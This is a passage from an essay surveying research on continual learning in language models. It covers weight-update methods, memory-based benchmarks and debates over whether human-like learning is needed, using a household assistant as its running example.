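These differences are impressive, but the model was small (1.3 billion weights) and learned only facts, which a system can already look up. Lin and colleagues want models to learn from their mistakes at tasks such as coding, but have not yet shown that the method can do this. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), adds memory slots to already trained models. It also tries a second way of choosing slots and finds that the balance between learning and forgetting depends on the task.

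### Models that write their own lessons

A language model adapts easily to whatever is in its current input. Two recent methods use this ability to produce better data for training the weights.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model in two roles. The "teacher" sees a question together with an expert's worked answer, while the "student" sees only the question. The student writes an answer of its own, and at each word, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If *x* is the question, *c* the expert's answer and *y* the student's, training reduces the average of

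log [ π(*y* | *x*) / π(*y* | *x*, *c*) ]

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability the student gives to its answer and π(*y* | *x*, *c*) is the probability the teacher gives to the same answer. (In practice, a version that reverses the comparison worked best.) The student only has to correct what it would have written anyway, so its weights should need less change than if it copied somebody else's text, and smaller changes tend to do less harm to other abilities.

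One test used articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's original training. The self-distilled model answered 89% of questions with every detail right, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that relied on the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%. In a separate test, one model learned three skills in turn and kept the earlier ones.

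Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and some forgetting remained. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with three billion weights, which learned too little from seeing the worked answers to be a good teacher. Student models also sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) examines other failures in models that reason at length before answering.

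In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) compare their method, SEAL, to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. SEAL has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes a list of its implications, and trains on the list. In the outer loop, the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The model then trains on the lists that led to the best scores to learn to write better ones.

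Training on the passage alone barely helped the model, which went from answering 32.7% of the questions correctly to 33.5%. After two rounds of the outer loop, training on its own notes brought it to 47.0%, just above the 46.3% it reached with notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

SEAL still forgets earlier passages. The model's scores on them gradually fell as it took in new ones. It is also slow, because testing one set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds with 50 passages and five sets of notes for each require 500 tests, which take about four to six hours if run one at a time. Every passage also has to come with questions and correct answers, which a remark about a rain jacket doesn't have.

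### Learning while reading

*Test-time training* adjusts the weights while the model is working. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) use it to handle very long texts. Most language models compare each new token with every earlier one, which gets slower as the text grows. Their model compares each new token with only the last 8,000 or so, and updates its weights to retain information from earlier text.

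After each 1,000 tokens, the model compares its predictions with the actual text and adjusts some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers. Those layers also contain a second set of weights that stays frozen to preserve older knowledge. The researchers chose starting weights that would predict well *after* such adjustments, a method called meta-learning, or learning to learn.

With a text of 128,000 tokens, the model was 2.7 times faster than a conventional model, which looks back over the whole text, and slightly better at predicting the next token. But it was much worse at recalling details. It found a pass-key hidden in a text of that length 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the conventional model. Squeezing a text into a limited number of weights keeps the general drift and drops whatever looks irrelevant, which could easily include a garlic allergy that somebody mentions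 once in a long conversation.

The initial training was also 3.4 times slower on short texts, which developers use for most of this training. In these experiments, the model started each new text with the same weights, so it carried nothing over between texts.

### Twenty facts in a row

A household assistant that learned through its weights would have to take in one small fact after another and keep the earlier ones usable. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested exactly this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*

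Researchers invented facts, most of which contradict what a model has already learned. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion weights, on one fact at a time, merging each change into its weights before starting the next. After it had learned twenty facts, they asked it about the first nineteen.

Some questions asked the model to state a fact or recognise a rewording of it. Others asked it to use the fact, for example to say how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid, or whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid with liquid nitrogen inside. Strict marking required the right conclusion. Lenient marking also accepted answers that stated the fact correctly but failed to apply it.

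The researchers compared several ways of teaching each fact. The crudest repeated one sentence in two formats. A richer version used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in a small scenario and contrasts with ordinary knowledge. They also tried distillation, with a teacher that had the fact in its prompt. These are the strict scores after the twentieth fact:

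| How the model learned every fact | Correct answers about facts 1–19 |
|---|---|
| One repeated statement | 1% |
| Distillation on answers the teacher wrote | 13% |
| Distillation on answers the student wrote | 27% or 31%, depending on the formula |
| 24 varied examples | 46% |

With a second set of invented facts, repeated statements scored 2.9% and varied examples 36.8%.

Putting the fact in the prompt worked much better than training the model on it. The original model answered 91% of the questions correctly when the prompt included the relevant fact and 4% when it didn't. These figures use lenient marking, so they aren't directly comparable with the table. A fairer comparison uses the model that had already learned all twenty facts from varied examples. On questions that required using a fact, it scored 77.4% under strict marking with the fact in its prompt and about 46% without it.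 Twenty sentences take up almost no room in a prompt, so for this kind of information, training took much more work and gave a worse result.

How well the model remembered a fact depended mostly on how it learned later ones. In another experiment, the model learned one fact and then ten more. Afterwards, it answered 8% or 9% of questions about the first fact if it had learned the later ten from repeated statements, and between 44% and 48% if it had learned them from varied examples. How it had learned the first fact made no clear difference. A resident who carefully explained an allergy would therefore gain little protection if the model learned its next ten facts from repeated statements.

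The model retained traces of the lost facts. O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements. Training had made the model more likely to produce a sentence stating the fact, and a median of 69% of that increase remained, measured on a logarithmic scale. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. This suggests that some of what Erden calls destruction is closer to a loss of access, though the evidence is indirect and nobody has shown that the model could recover those answers.

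More worryingly, after the model learned twenty facts from varied examples, its score on 100 unrelated questions dropped from 81.0% to 62.3%. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and following a required format. Twenty facts is a small number for a household robot, since a family could easily tell it that many in an afternoon.

There are reasons to expect better results in other settings. "The resident cycles to work" contradicts nothing the model has learned, so it may be easier to absorb than a statement that a metal melts in the cold. The repeated statements also changed the weights more than the varied examples did, so part of the difference may come from the size of the changes. O'Neill and colleagues tried to stop successive updates from overlapping, without clear gain, but they did not test sparse memory finetuning. Lin and colleagues' model handled 1,000 facts with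 far less damage, although those were real trivia, some of which it could probably answer already.

The results also complicate the case for self-distillation. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it worked better than ordinary fine-tuning when they trained a model on a whole collection of articles together. O'Neill and colleagues taught one fact at a time and found that it worked worse than ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples. The best method may well depend on how much a model is taught at once, and in a home people teach it through single remarks.

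### From the laboratory to the home

Nearly all of these experiments teach the model with expert answers, exam questions or automatic scores, which are clearer than the reactions a household robot would get from a family. If a resident sighs when the robot brings an umbrella, the cause might be the umbrella, the rain or a phone call from work, and training on the wrong guess would weaken behaviour that was fine. People also joke and change their minds, and a bored teenager may deliberately teach the robot nonsense. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary conversations to future work.

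Privacy is a second obstacle. Replay keeps old data, which in a home means years of recordings of family life. If the family asks the company to delete something the model learned, engineers still have to find it in the weights. The traces that O'Neill and colleagues found also make deletion hard to check, because a model that no longer answers a question about a fact may still contain signs of it.

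Dohare and colleagues note that the usual way to add a lot of new data is to discard the old network and train another from scratch, which may cost millions of dollars each time for a large language model. Small updates are far cheaper, but someone still has to run them and check that the model hasn't become worse at other tasks, such as mathematics.

The hardest practical problem may be that one set of weights usually serves a great many people. As Tandon and colleagues point out, even a chatbot retrained every hour would be the same for everybody at any given moment, whereas each person's brain learns from one life. Suppose two families use the two-weight network, and for the input (1, 0), one wants the answer 3 and the other wants 1. Training on both answers leads to 2, which is wrong for both families, and more training won't help unless the input also identifies which family is asking.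 Shared weights could also leak secrets. If the model were trained on Theo's remarks about the wedding slideshow, it could reveal them when answering Aria.

A company could instead give each household its own small set of added weights, like those that Fallah and colleagues' system loads into a running model. At 50 megabytes per set, 100 million households would need five petabytes of storage, which a large company could afford. Running the models would be harder than storing the weights, because computers serve people most cheaply when they process many requests together on identical weights. The company would also have to test 100 million slightly different models for safety.

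## Can current systems learn on the job?

An assistant can avoid most of these problems by leaving its weights unchanged and storing what it learns elsewhere. People in the industry disagree about how much this approach can achieve. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Dwarkesh Patel wrote in June 2025 that language models' lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that August that the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, a prediction that benchmarks from that year make it possible to check.

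### How a frozen model adapts

In-context learning lets a frozen model change its behaviour. If the input describes three wet mornings on which the resident asked for a jacket, the model will probably predict that the resident will ask for one on the fourth.

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process their input in a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the model draw on earlier parts of the input, giving more weight to the relevant ones. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that this operation can imitate a step of training.

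The two-weight network shows how. After one training step on its first lesson, that the input (1, 1) should give 2, it predicted 1 for the new input (1, 0). A frozen model can reach the same prediction by applying a fixed formula to the examples in its input:

prediction = ½ × Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Here *x* is the new input, and *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the input and answer of example *i*. The product *xᵢ* · *x* measures how similar the two inputs are, and ½ is the size of the training step. With the one example, the prediction is ½ × 2 × (1 × 1 + 1 × 0) = 1. The frozen model gives the same answer as the trained network without any change to its weights.

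This kind of learning disappears when the conversation ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* adds that it probably recombines ideas the model already has and doesn't form new ones.

To keep what it learns on the job, an assistant has to write it down. When a long session fills the context window, the assistant can summarise the session and continue from the summary, which engineers call compaction. For later sessions, it can save notes or skills (instructions or small programs for a particular job). *Prosaic Continual Learning* treats notes and compaction as functionally the same, because in both cases the model reads text it wrote earlier.

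The model still has to judge when a note matters. A household robot should remember the garlic allergy at dinner, but not mention it while watering the plants. The essay describes an irrelevant note about an apple that Claude ignored but another model, Kimi K2.5, always brought up.

### Forty questions about one database

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) measures whether a system improves with practice. It has six long tasks, each a series of related problems that share a hidden pattern. The pattern is specific to the task, so a model can't have learned it in training and has to learn it while working through the problems.

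| Task | Problems | What experience can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping which parts of a radio band are in use | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including those that are silent at the moment |
| Fixing bugs in two open-source programs | 19 bugs | Where the relevant code is and how to test it |
| Estimating survival from a fictional disease | 20 rounds, from five studies | Which traits predict survival, though each study labels them differently |
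| Answering questions about a database | 40 questions | What the tables and columns mean |
| Playing poker | 120 hands | How each opponent bets |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 years | How fast sales of each kind of product grow |

A high score doesn't prove that a system has learned anything, because a strong model may do well from the start. The researchers therefore ran each system in two ways. In the *stateful* run, it carried its history from one problem to the next. In the *stateless* run, it faced the same problems with no memory of the others. The gain on problem *t* is the difference in reward:

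gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless)

The tasks use different scales, so the researchers divide the average gain by the room the system had to improve:

normalised gain = (average stateful reward − average stateless reward) / (maximum reward − average stateless reward)

A system would score 100% if experience raised its performance to the maximum, and below zero if it performed worse with its memory than without it.

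The database holds Amazon office products, electronics and musical instruments, along with their reviews. The researchers gave the columns cryptic names, such as "vrf" for verified purchases, and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent isn't told any of this. It may send up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each question. A correct answer scores 1 − (queries used / 15), and a wrong answer scores 0.

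One question is how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent that already knows the right table and column needs one query and scores 14/15, or about 0.93. An agent that has to find them again might need three queries and score 0.80. Misunderstanding a column lowers the score far more than using extra queries, since a wrong answer scores zero.

The database changes after question 20, and the agent has to notice. The review dates for musical instruments move into separate columns for year and month, and 30% of the old entries go blank. A new column holds the current electronics prices, but the old price column remains. This last change is particularly easy to miss because a query that uses the old column still returns a number, without an error message. A household robot faces the same problem when the resident has bought a car but the note about cycling is still in its files.

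The best system on this task was Claude Sonnet 4.6 working through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It averaged 0.205 per question without its history and 0.551 with it, so its normalised gain was

(0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205) ≈ 0.44.

These are some of the results across all six tasks, with the cost of one run through them:

| How the system kept its experience | Model | Normalised gain | Cost |
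|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the input | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which compacts long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in the input | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| A notepad that the model rewrites | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE, a playbook that grows after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
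| A notepad that the model rewrites | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that the simplest method beats dedicated memory systems. The margins of error at the top of the table overlap, and the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, has slightly different figures, with Claude Code and plain history tied at 24.1%. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as the full history did. The safer conclusion is that elaborate memory added no extra gain, and ACE cost over three times as much as plain history for less than half the gain.

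A best score of 25.4% also sounds worse than it is, because 100% isn't achievable in practice. To get 100% on the database task, an agent would have to answer all forty questions, including those that require counting, without running a single query. To get 100% on the bugs, it would have to fix each one in a single step. Nobody has published a human score for comparison, though Snorkel AI is working on one for some of the tasks.

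The models are also out of date. The newest came out in April 2026, and the leaderboard still lists only the original twelve systems. Snorkel AI's site has scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on other tests, but not on this one.

### When experience makes things worse

Some systems relied too heavily on their latest result. In the sales task, an agent concluded after one round that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. Its score fell from 0.945 to 0.936. It then concluded that it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of about 16% a year, up to 580 bed frames. It was correcting for its last error rather than checking the forecast against the years of sales history it had.

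In other cases, systems kept relying on an early wrong conclusion even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Asawa and colleagues describe this as a common failure. It hurts performance in the database task because what an agent learned before the migration may be false afterwards.

An agent can also have the right information and not use it. In the disease task, one agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. Its current study didn't measure the traits that defined 28 of these groups, though earlier studies had measured such traits. The agent decided that the 28 belonged to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same estimate.

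The worst failure was in poker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger compulsory bet) over 120 hands when it played each hand with no memory, but only 115 when it kept a notepad. Five of the twelve systems did worse with memory. The opponents change during the game, from one who never folds to others who fold often or bet aggressively, so notes about one opponent probably misled the model about the next.

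### Notes or training?

None of those systems changed its weights. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, compare methods that do with methods that don't. In July 2026 they reported on eight methods, all using the same small model, Qwen3-8B:

- **Prompting** (GEPA and ACE) rewrites the model's instructions or adds to a playbook.
- **Supervised training** adjusts the weights to fit correct answers, either directly or by self-distillation. Here the teacher was the model as it stood before the latest round of training.
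- **Reinforcement learning** (GRPO and SDPO) adjusts the weights using the model's own attempts.
- **Compression** (Cartridges and In-place TTT) squeezes information into a small add-on or into temporary changes to the weights.

They tested these methods on different ways in which the world can change:

| What changes | Test | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Using tools, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting level in all three | GEPA improved by almost 40% in finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology |
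| Individual facts | Wikipedia edits between November 2025 and February 2026 | GRPO learned some new facts without losing old ones | Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
| A slow trend | Predicting share prices from company reports, 2015–2020 | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years | Both prompting methods and GRPO got worse on later years |
| The agent's surroundings, through its own actions | Chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail | With ACE, a larger Qwen model's success on three-step chains rose from 32.4% to 46.5% | Every method came close to zero on ten-step chains |

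The same method can be the best choice in one row and among the worst in another. Self-distillation preserves what a model has already learned, which is useful when it has to learn a new subject but harmful when an old fact becomes false. Harrington and colleagues call the inability to discard an outdated fact "catastrophic memorizing". A household robot needs to handle both cases, often in the same week.

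Notes did not fully protect old knowledge either. GEPA learned the most new Wikipedia facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, even though the model's weights had not changed. The rewritten instructions evidently interfered with the model's recall of those facts.

Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompting alone isn't enough in most of these situations. This may be due as much to the model as to the method. Qwen3-8B is small and ran without extended reasoning, and using notes well takes judgment.

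### Agents that build their own tools

Experiments with much stronger models show how much an agent can learn while its weights stay frozen. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had agents play chess against Stockfish, a chess program, and limited its search to make it beatable. Every game began with an empty context window. Between rounds, the model studied its 16 practice games and revised a store of notes, strategies and programs for later games. The researchers then scored it on 12 separate games against opponents of similar strength and 12 against stronger ones.

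Claude Fable 5's score rose from 37.5% at the start to an average of 73.3% over the last five of 20 rounds. Claude Opus 5 rose from 25.0% to 66.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from almost nothing to 36.9%. The starting scores are rough because each round had only 12 games, but luck is unlikely to explain improvements of this size. Gains against the stronger opponents were generally smaller.

One Claude Fable 5 agent wrote its own chess program and then fixed the program's mistakes. It added a search for escapes after the program left its king under attack, and it changed how the program valued repetition after the program repeated moves and drew games it was winning. Under Voss and Jovanović's distinction, this counts as internal intelligence because no engineer supplied the solutions.

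Other models had the same opportunities but made little use of them. In chess, GPT-5.6 Luna made about 98% of the relevant decisions without using anything it had saved, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 87% that way. For the models that improved most, the figure was between 2% and 6%. In one run, GPT-5.5 repeatedly wrote itself an instruction to load its saved program immediately, but then spent its first moves listing files.

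A system that learned well in some games could get worse at others. On board games, GPT-5.6 Sol improved the most for its cost, by an estimated 298 percentage points per $1,000 of learning, compared with 57 for Claude Fable 5. But in NetHack, a long dungeon game, its average score fell from about 570 to 420, while Claude Opus 5.5's rose from about 2,000 to 6,000, helped by lessons such as when and how to pray safely. Saved tools can also hurt performance. Claude Opus 5 had been improving at Go until an error in a tool it made caused a sharp drop in the last round.

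Singh and colleagues did not separate the value of experience from that of extra thinking time. A model that has read a lot about chess programming could write a decent chess program without playing a game. The repairs are better evidence of learning, because the model made them in response to its own defeats.

### Thirty days at the office

Work as an assistant is closer to the household case than chess is. In *SCLATE*, Jung, Salekin and colleagues at Apple (2026) ran agents through 30 simulated workdays with 346 rounds of tasks, closing each session before the next began. They combined ten models with ten set-ups, each pairing a harness (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input) with a type of memory.

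Wherever Jung and colleagues could compare memory with no memory in the same harness, memory helped. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, for example, passed 48.6% of rounds without memory, 60.4% with the built-in notes, and 74.0% with an added system called Hindsight. Added memory usually beat the built-in kind but, as they stress, not reliably: it did better in 38 of 50 comparisons and worse in 11.

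This is more consistent with the results of Continual Learning Bench than it appears, because models without a memory system in that test still had the full history in their input. Here, closing the session removed the history, so some record was better than none. Gemini 3.7 Flash made up for part of the loss by searching transcripts of old sessions, which most other models rarely did even though they had the same search tool.

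Jung and colleagues also found that a model can learn to use its memory better. They trained a model with only four billion weights on the first 20 days and tested it on the last ten. With Claude Code and Mem0, its success rate rose from 10.1% to 21.8%. In another set-up, 40.6% of the facts the model saved after training contained working rules it would need later, up from 23.6%. Accuracy rose in all six set-ups they trained, though three of the increases could be due to chance.

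ARC-AGI-3, an interactive puzzle test, measures only how well a system picks up a skill within one environment. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on it in one set-up. A high score is good evidence that a system can learn during a session, but little evidence of what it would remember a week later.

The benchmarks agree that systems with frozen weights can improve through experience, and that how much they improve depends heavily on the model. Many of the failures occur because the system doesn't consult or revise a record, even though the information was available.

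### Can an imitator learn to learn?

Steven Byrnes, who objected to the comparison between teenage drivers and self-driving cars, thinks that better notes solve the wrong problem. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. His examples of "real" continual learning are AlphaZero, which learned by playing a vast number of games against itself, and a 15-year-old who becomes a world expert over twenty years that no set of notes would let them skip.

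The argument in the title concerns pre-training, in which a model learns by imitating text. It goes like this:

1. A program learns the video game Breakout from scratch, adjusting its weights as it plays.
2. A transformer watches a million steps of this and learns to predict the program's next move.
3. Developers freeze the transformer's weights and let it play on by itself.
4. The original program would keep improving, because its weights keep changing. To match it, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes while its own weights stay fixed.

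Byrnes expects the transformer to copy the play it has seen, but not to go on to discover much better strategies. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could work out the program's learning method and run it, but a transformer is limited to what transformers can compute.

Byrnes accepts von Oswald's result that a model can imitate a few steps of training within its input. A reader of the essay argues that a transformer with *D* layers can carry out at most roughly *D* steps, not millions, however long its input is, because information only moves up through the layers.

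Byrnes also proposes training a language model on text from which all linear algebra has been removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its input. Nobody has run this experiment, but Byrnes predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrix multiplication, and before that matrices. A student's brain changes as she reads, so she can use what she learned last week to understand this week's material, while the model's weights stay the same throughout.

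Several readers replied that once a model has worked out what a matrix is, it can write a clear explanation and start its next step from there. Byrnes answers that the explanation is only another paragraph of textbook, which the model must process from the beginning every time it produces a word.

Whether Byrnes or the readers are right depends on how many new concepts must build on one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 100 layers and needs ten of them to absorb one new concept from a good explanation. It could then learn a chain of ten concepts, each building on the last, which might be enough for eigenvectors but not for a whole new science. With better explanations, each concept would need fewer layers. Nobody has measured these quantities, so Byrnes's confident "no" and the readers' "perhaps" are both guesses.

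A second reply is that the leading models are not trained by imitation alone. Reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards a model for using information it finds during the task, which could teach it to learn within a session. Byrnes concedes that the essay takes no position on how much today's leading models depend on imitation, which narrows its conclusion considerably.

Readers also offered experiments in which transformers trained on records of other programs learning. Byrnes asked for a case in which the transformer outperformed anything in those records. The reader who suggested the most promising paper looked again and agreed that they had misread its graph. Another reader trained a small network to imitate a strategy for choosing between slot machines over 50 rounds, and the network kept working until round 100. But that task is very simple, and the network was an older type that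 carries a memory forward from step to step.

Byrnes expects somebody to build a system that keeps learning, using code that actually updates its weights.

The benchmark results neither confirm nor refute this argument. Claude Fable 5's chess program improved with practice, but it used chess programming ideas that people have written about for decades. The database task had columns that were new to the models but involved familiar concepts, such as price. "The resident cycles to work" is also new information in familiar terms, so Byrnes's objection mostly doesn't apply to learning a family's habits.

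### What is left of "cannot learn on the fly"

Dupoux and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that AI models learn essentially nothing once deployed. This is true of the leading models' weights but false of the assistants built on those models. An agent that loses at chess, repairs its program and wins more often in later games has learned something after release, and so has an office assistant that passes 50% more rounds because of its notes.

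Premise 4 therefore holds only in a weaker form. Systems with frozen weights can learn things on the spot if they can record them using concepts they already have, but they do this unreliably, and nobody has shown that they can build up a large body of new concepts this way.

The unreliability may not last, because it varies greatly between models released within months of one another, and training reduced it even in a very small model. It is most serious when something the system learned earlier stops being true, as with the old price column. The tests probably overstate how well the systems learn, because a lost game or a failed task is a much clearer signal than a resident's sigh. Even the best model often failed in NormGym, where it had to learn a hidden rule largely by watching others.

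The doubt about new concepts rests instead on an argument and an experiment that nobody has run, so more benchmarks about databases and office work won't settle it. Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The published results show real progress, but taking notes made one system worse at poker, so the problem is not solved.

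## Is human-like learning necessary for useful AI?

Premise 5 is that human-like learning is *the* way to build an assistant that fits in with people, so a critic can refute it by showing one other way that works. The usual analogy is the airplane, which flies without flapping its wings.

### Wings that don't flap

A bird's wings both lift the bird and drive it forward. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched a flying machine with a fixed wing for lift and a separate device for thrust, and airliners still work this way. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig compare AI to flight in their standard AI textbook, noting that aeronautical engineers don't aim to build machines that can fool pigeons.

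The analogy suggests asking what the household robot's learning is for. The resident mentions the bicycle on Monday, and the robot has to bring the right jacket on Thursday. If a text file can preserve the information until then, the robot's designers don't need to copy what happens in a human housemate's brain.

Proponents can reply that the analogy with flight assumes we already know which parts of human learning are essential, like lift, and which are incidental, like flapping. The Wright brothers did copy some of what birds do. Wilbur Wright noticed that buzzards recover their balance by twisting their wingtips, and the brothers built wings that twisted, which helped them control their gliders. Someone who thinks minds work by steadily building up connected knowledge will consider that process essential. An airliner also can't land on a branch as a bird can, and an AI that doesn't learn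 like a human may be similarly unsuited to a family home.

The analogy therefore shows that imitation may be unnecessary, but only a working machine can show that it *is* unnecessary for a given job.

### The Bitter Lesson

*Learning the Bitter Lesson at EconLog* (2026) summarises "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay on the history of AI by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Researchers keep expecting the next advance to come from specialised human expertise, the summary says, but methods that use more computing power keep outperforming those that rely on it. In chess, the classic case, researchers had spent decades trying to give programs the concepts that strong players use, but IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly by examining around 200 million positions a second, which no person does.

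AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, fits the lesson better than Deep Blue. Grandmasters helped tune how Deep Blue evaluated positions, and the DARPA history that Voss and Jovanović use places it in the era of hand-written rules.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" counts against some versions of human-like AI, particularly cognitive architectures, whose designers decide in advance what structures a mind should have. It also counts against the hand-written parts of Tenenbaum's physics models. It doesn't count against learning, which Sutton named, along with search, as one of the two methods that benefit most from extra computing power. He ends the essay by asking for agents that can make discoveries as people do, without people building the discoveries in.

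It also generalises from fields where researchers lacked computing power. A household robot mostly lacks information about one family, and more computing power won't give it more chances to observe them, for example on wet mornings.

### Continual, but not from people

People often cite Richard Sutton's Bitter Lesson to defend large language models, but Sutton is not satisfied with them. He left the AI company Keen Technologies to start Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, he wrote that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. On Sequoia Capital's podcast page about Oak Lab, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he objects even to the term "continual learning", because "all learning is continual" and he considers a separate training phase odd.

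Sutton and Javed call the argument behind this the *big world hypothesis*. The world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent's beliefs about it are always approximations, and the agent has to keep correcting them for the part of the world it is in. On this view, no training set would ever be big enough. Dupoux and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from heavy-tailed data, but they want machines to learn partly as children do, whereas Sutton and Javed want agents to learn from their own experience "rather than from us". Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data (training examples made by machines) "a big mistake".

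The abstract of a talk Sutton gave in 2025, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, outlines the design. Every component learns continually. Each weight also has its own step size, which controls how far the weight moves after an error, and the system learns the step sizes too. A weight that encodes something stable could then move very little while one that tracks a family's routine moves quickly. The agent also keeps inventing its own abstractions, in five steps. For the household robot they might go like this:

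1. It constructs a feature, a pattern worth noticing, such as "the jacket is by the door".
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that true.
3. It learns a routine for doing so, which researchers call an option.
4. It learns a model of the routine: fetching the jacket takes a minute and fails if the jacket is in the wash.
5. It plans with the model, and fetches the jacket before the resident starts tying their shoes.

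Sutton and Javed aim to build a mind with a trillion adjustable parameters that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, but they have not yet built one. They also describe catastrophic forgetting as "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, though in the published experiments that method cured only the loss of plasticity.

Still, the design shows that "continual" and "human-like" are different requirements. An Oak agent would learn incrementally and during ordinary activity, as people do, but it would not depend on human teaching or human text, and the outline does not require it to learn from few examples. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), an essay by Dwarkesh Patel, describes another example, Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and keeps learning after release from which edits they accept. Unlike a person,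 it handles more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective.

### One lesson, a million copies

A company can also copy a trained model, which it can't do with a trained person. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) imagines a person who has to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would pay to train such a person, who could then work on only one project at a time. A company can pay to train a model that way because it spreads the cost over billions of sessions. If a training run costs $1 billion and the model then handles ten billion sessions, training adds ten cents to each. People need to learn quickly partly because they have only one lifetime to use what they learn. A model that needs far more data than a person may still do the same work for less money.

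Copies of a model could also pool what they learn. If a million robots each learned to open a different new kind of door handle, one update could teach all of them to open all million kinds. Patel expects future models to improve partly by combining what they learn from their work for all their users.

But copying helps much more with some kinds of knowledge than with others. Door handles are the same in every house, so all the robots can share what one learns from a set of examples. Theo's secret about the slideshow matters in only one house. Copying is therefore a good answer to the claim that AI must learn *everything* from few examples, but a poor answer to premise 2, which is about local knowledge.

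Serving local knowledge from a model's weights may also be expensive. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel estimates that a large model needs more than about 2,400 simultaneous conversations on identical weights to make full use of its computers. A big company with its own version of the model could reach that number, but one person's version might use over 100 times as much computing for the same work. If that is right, banks will get models that learn in their weights long before families do, and families will have to rely on notes and small add-ons in the meantime.

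### Patel's video editor

Patel's forecasts changed so much between June 2025 and November 2026 that both sides can quote him. In June 2025 he argued that the AI of the time could not replace most office workers, even if companies had years to adapt to it. He rated models at about "5/10" on simple language tasks for his podcast, and they did not improve because he could not give them the kind of feedback that makes an employee better. He wrote that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice.

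Patel used learning the saxophone as an analogy. A student tries to play, makes a mistake, and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and a beginner reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. If this repeats with one new student after another, none of them will be able to play, however good the notes become. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn a job's details and an employer's preferences as well as a person does.

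Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, answered in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that much of this was a matter of technique. If a model starts to write well after seeing a few paragraphs in Patel's style, Patel can give it a collection of them first. If it keeps undoing an improvement to a program because its summary left out the reason, someone can explain the reason in a code comment, as human programmers do. He added that employers spend years training people, and almost nobody had put that sort of effort into training a model for one job. A specialised model could handle the cases it knew and pass unusual ones to a supervisor, as junior staff do. Mowshowitz guessed that the eventual fix would not look exactly like learning "like a human".

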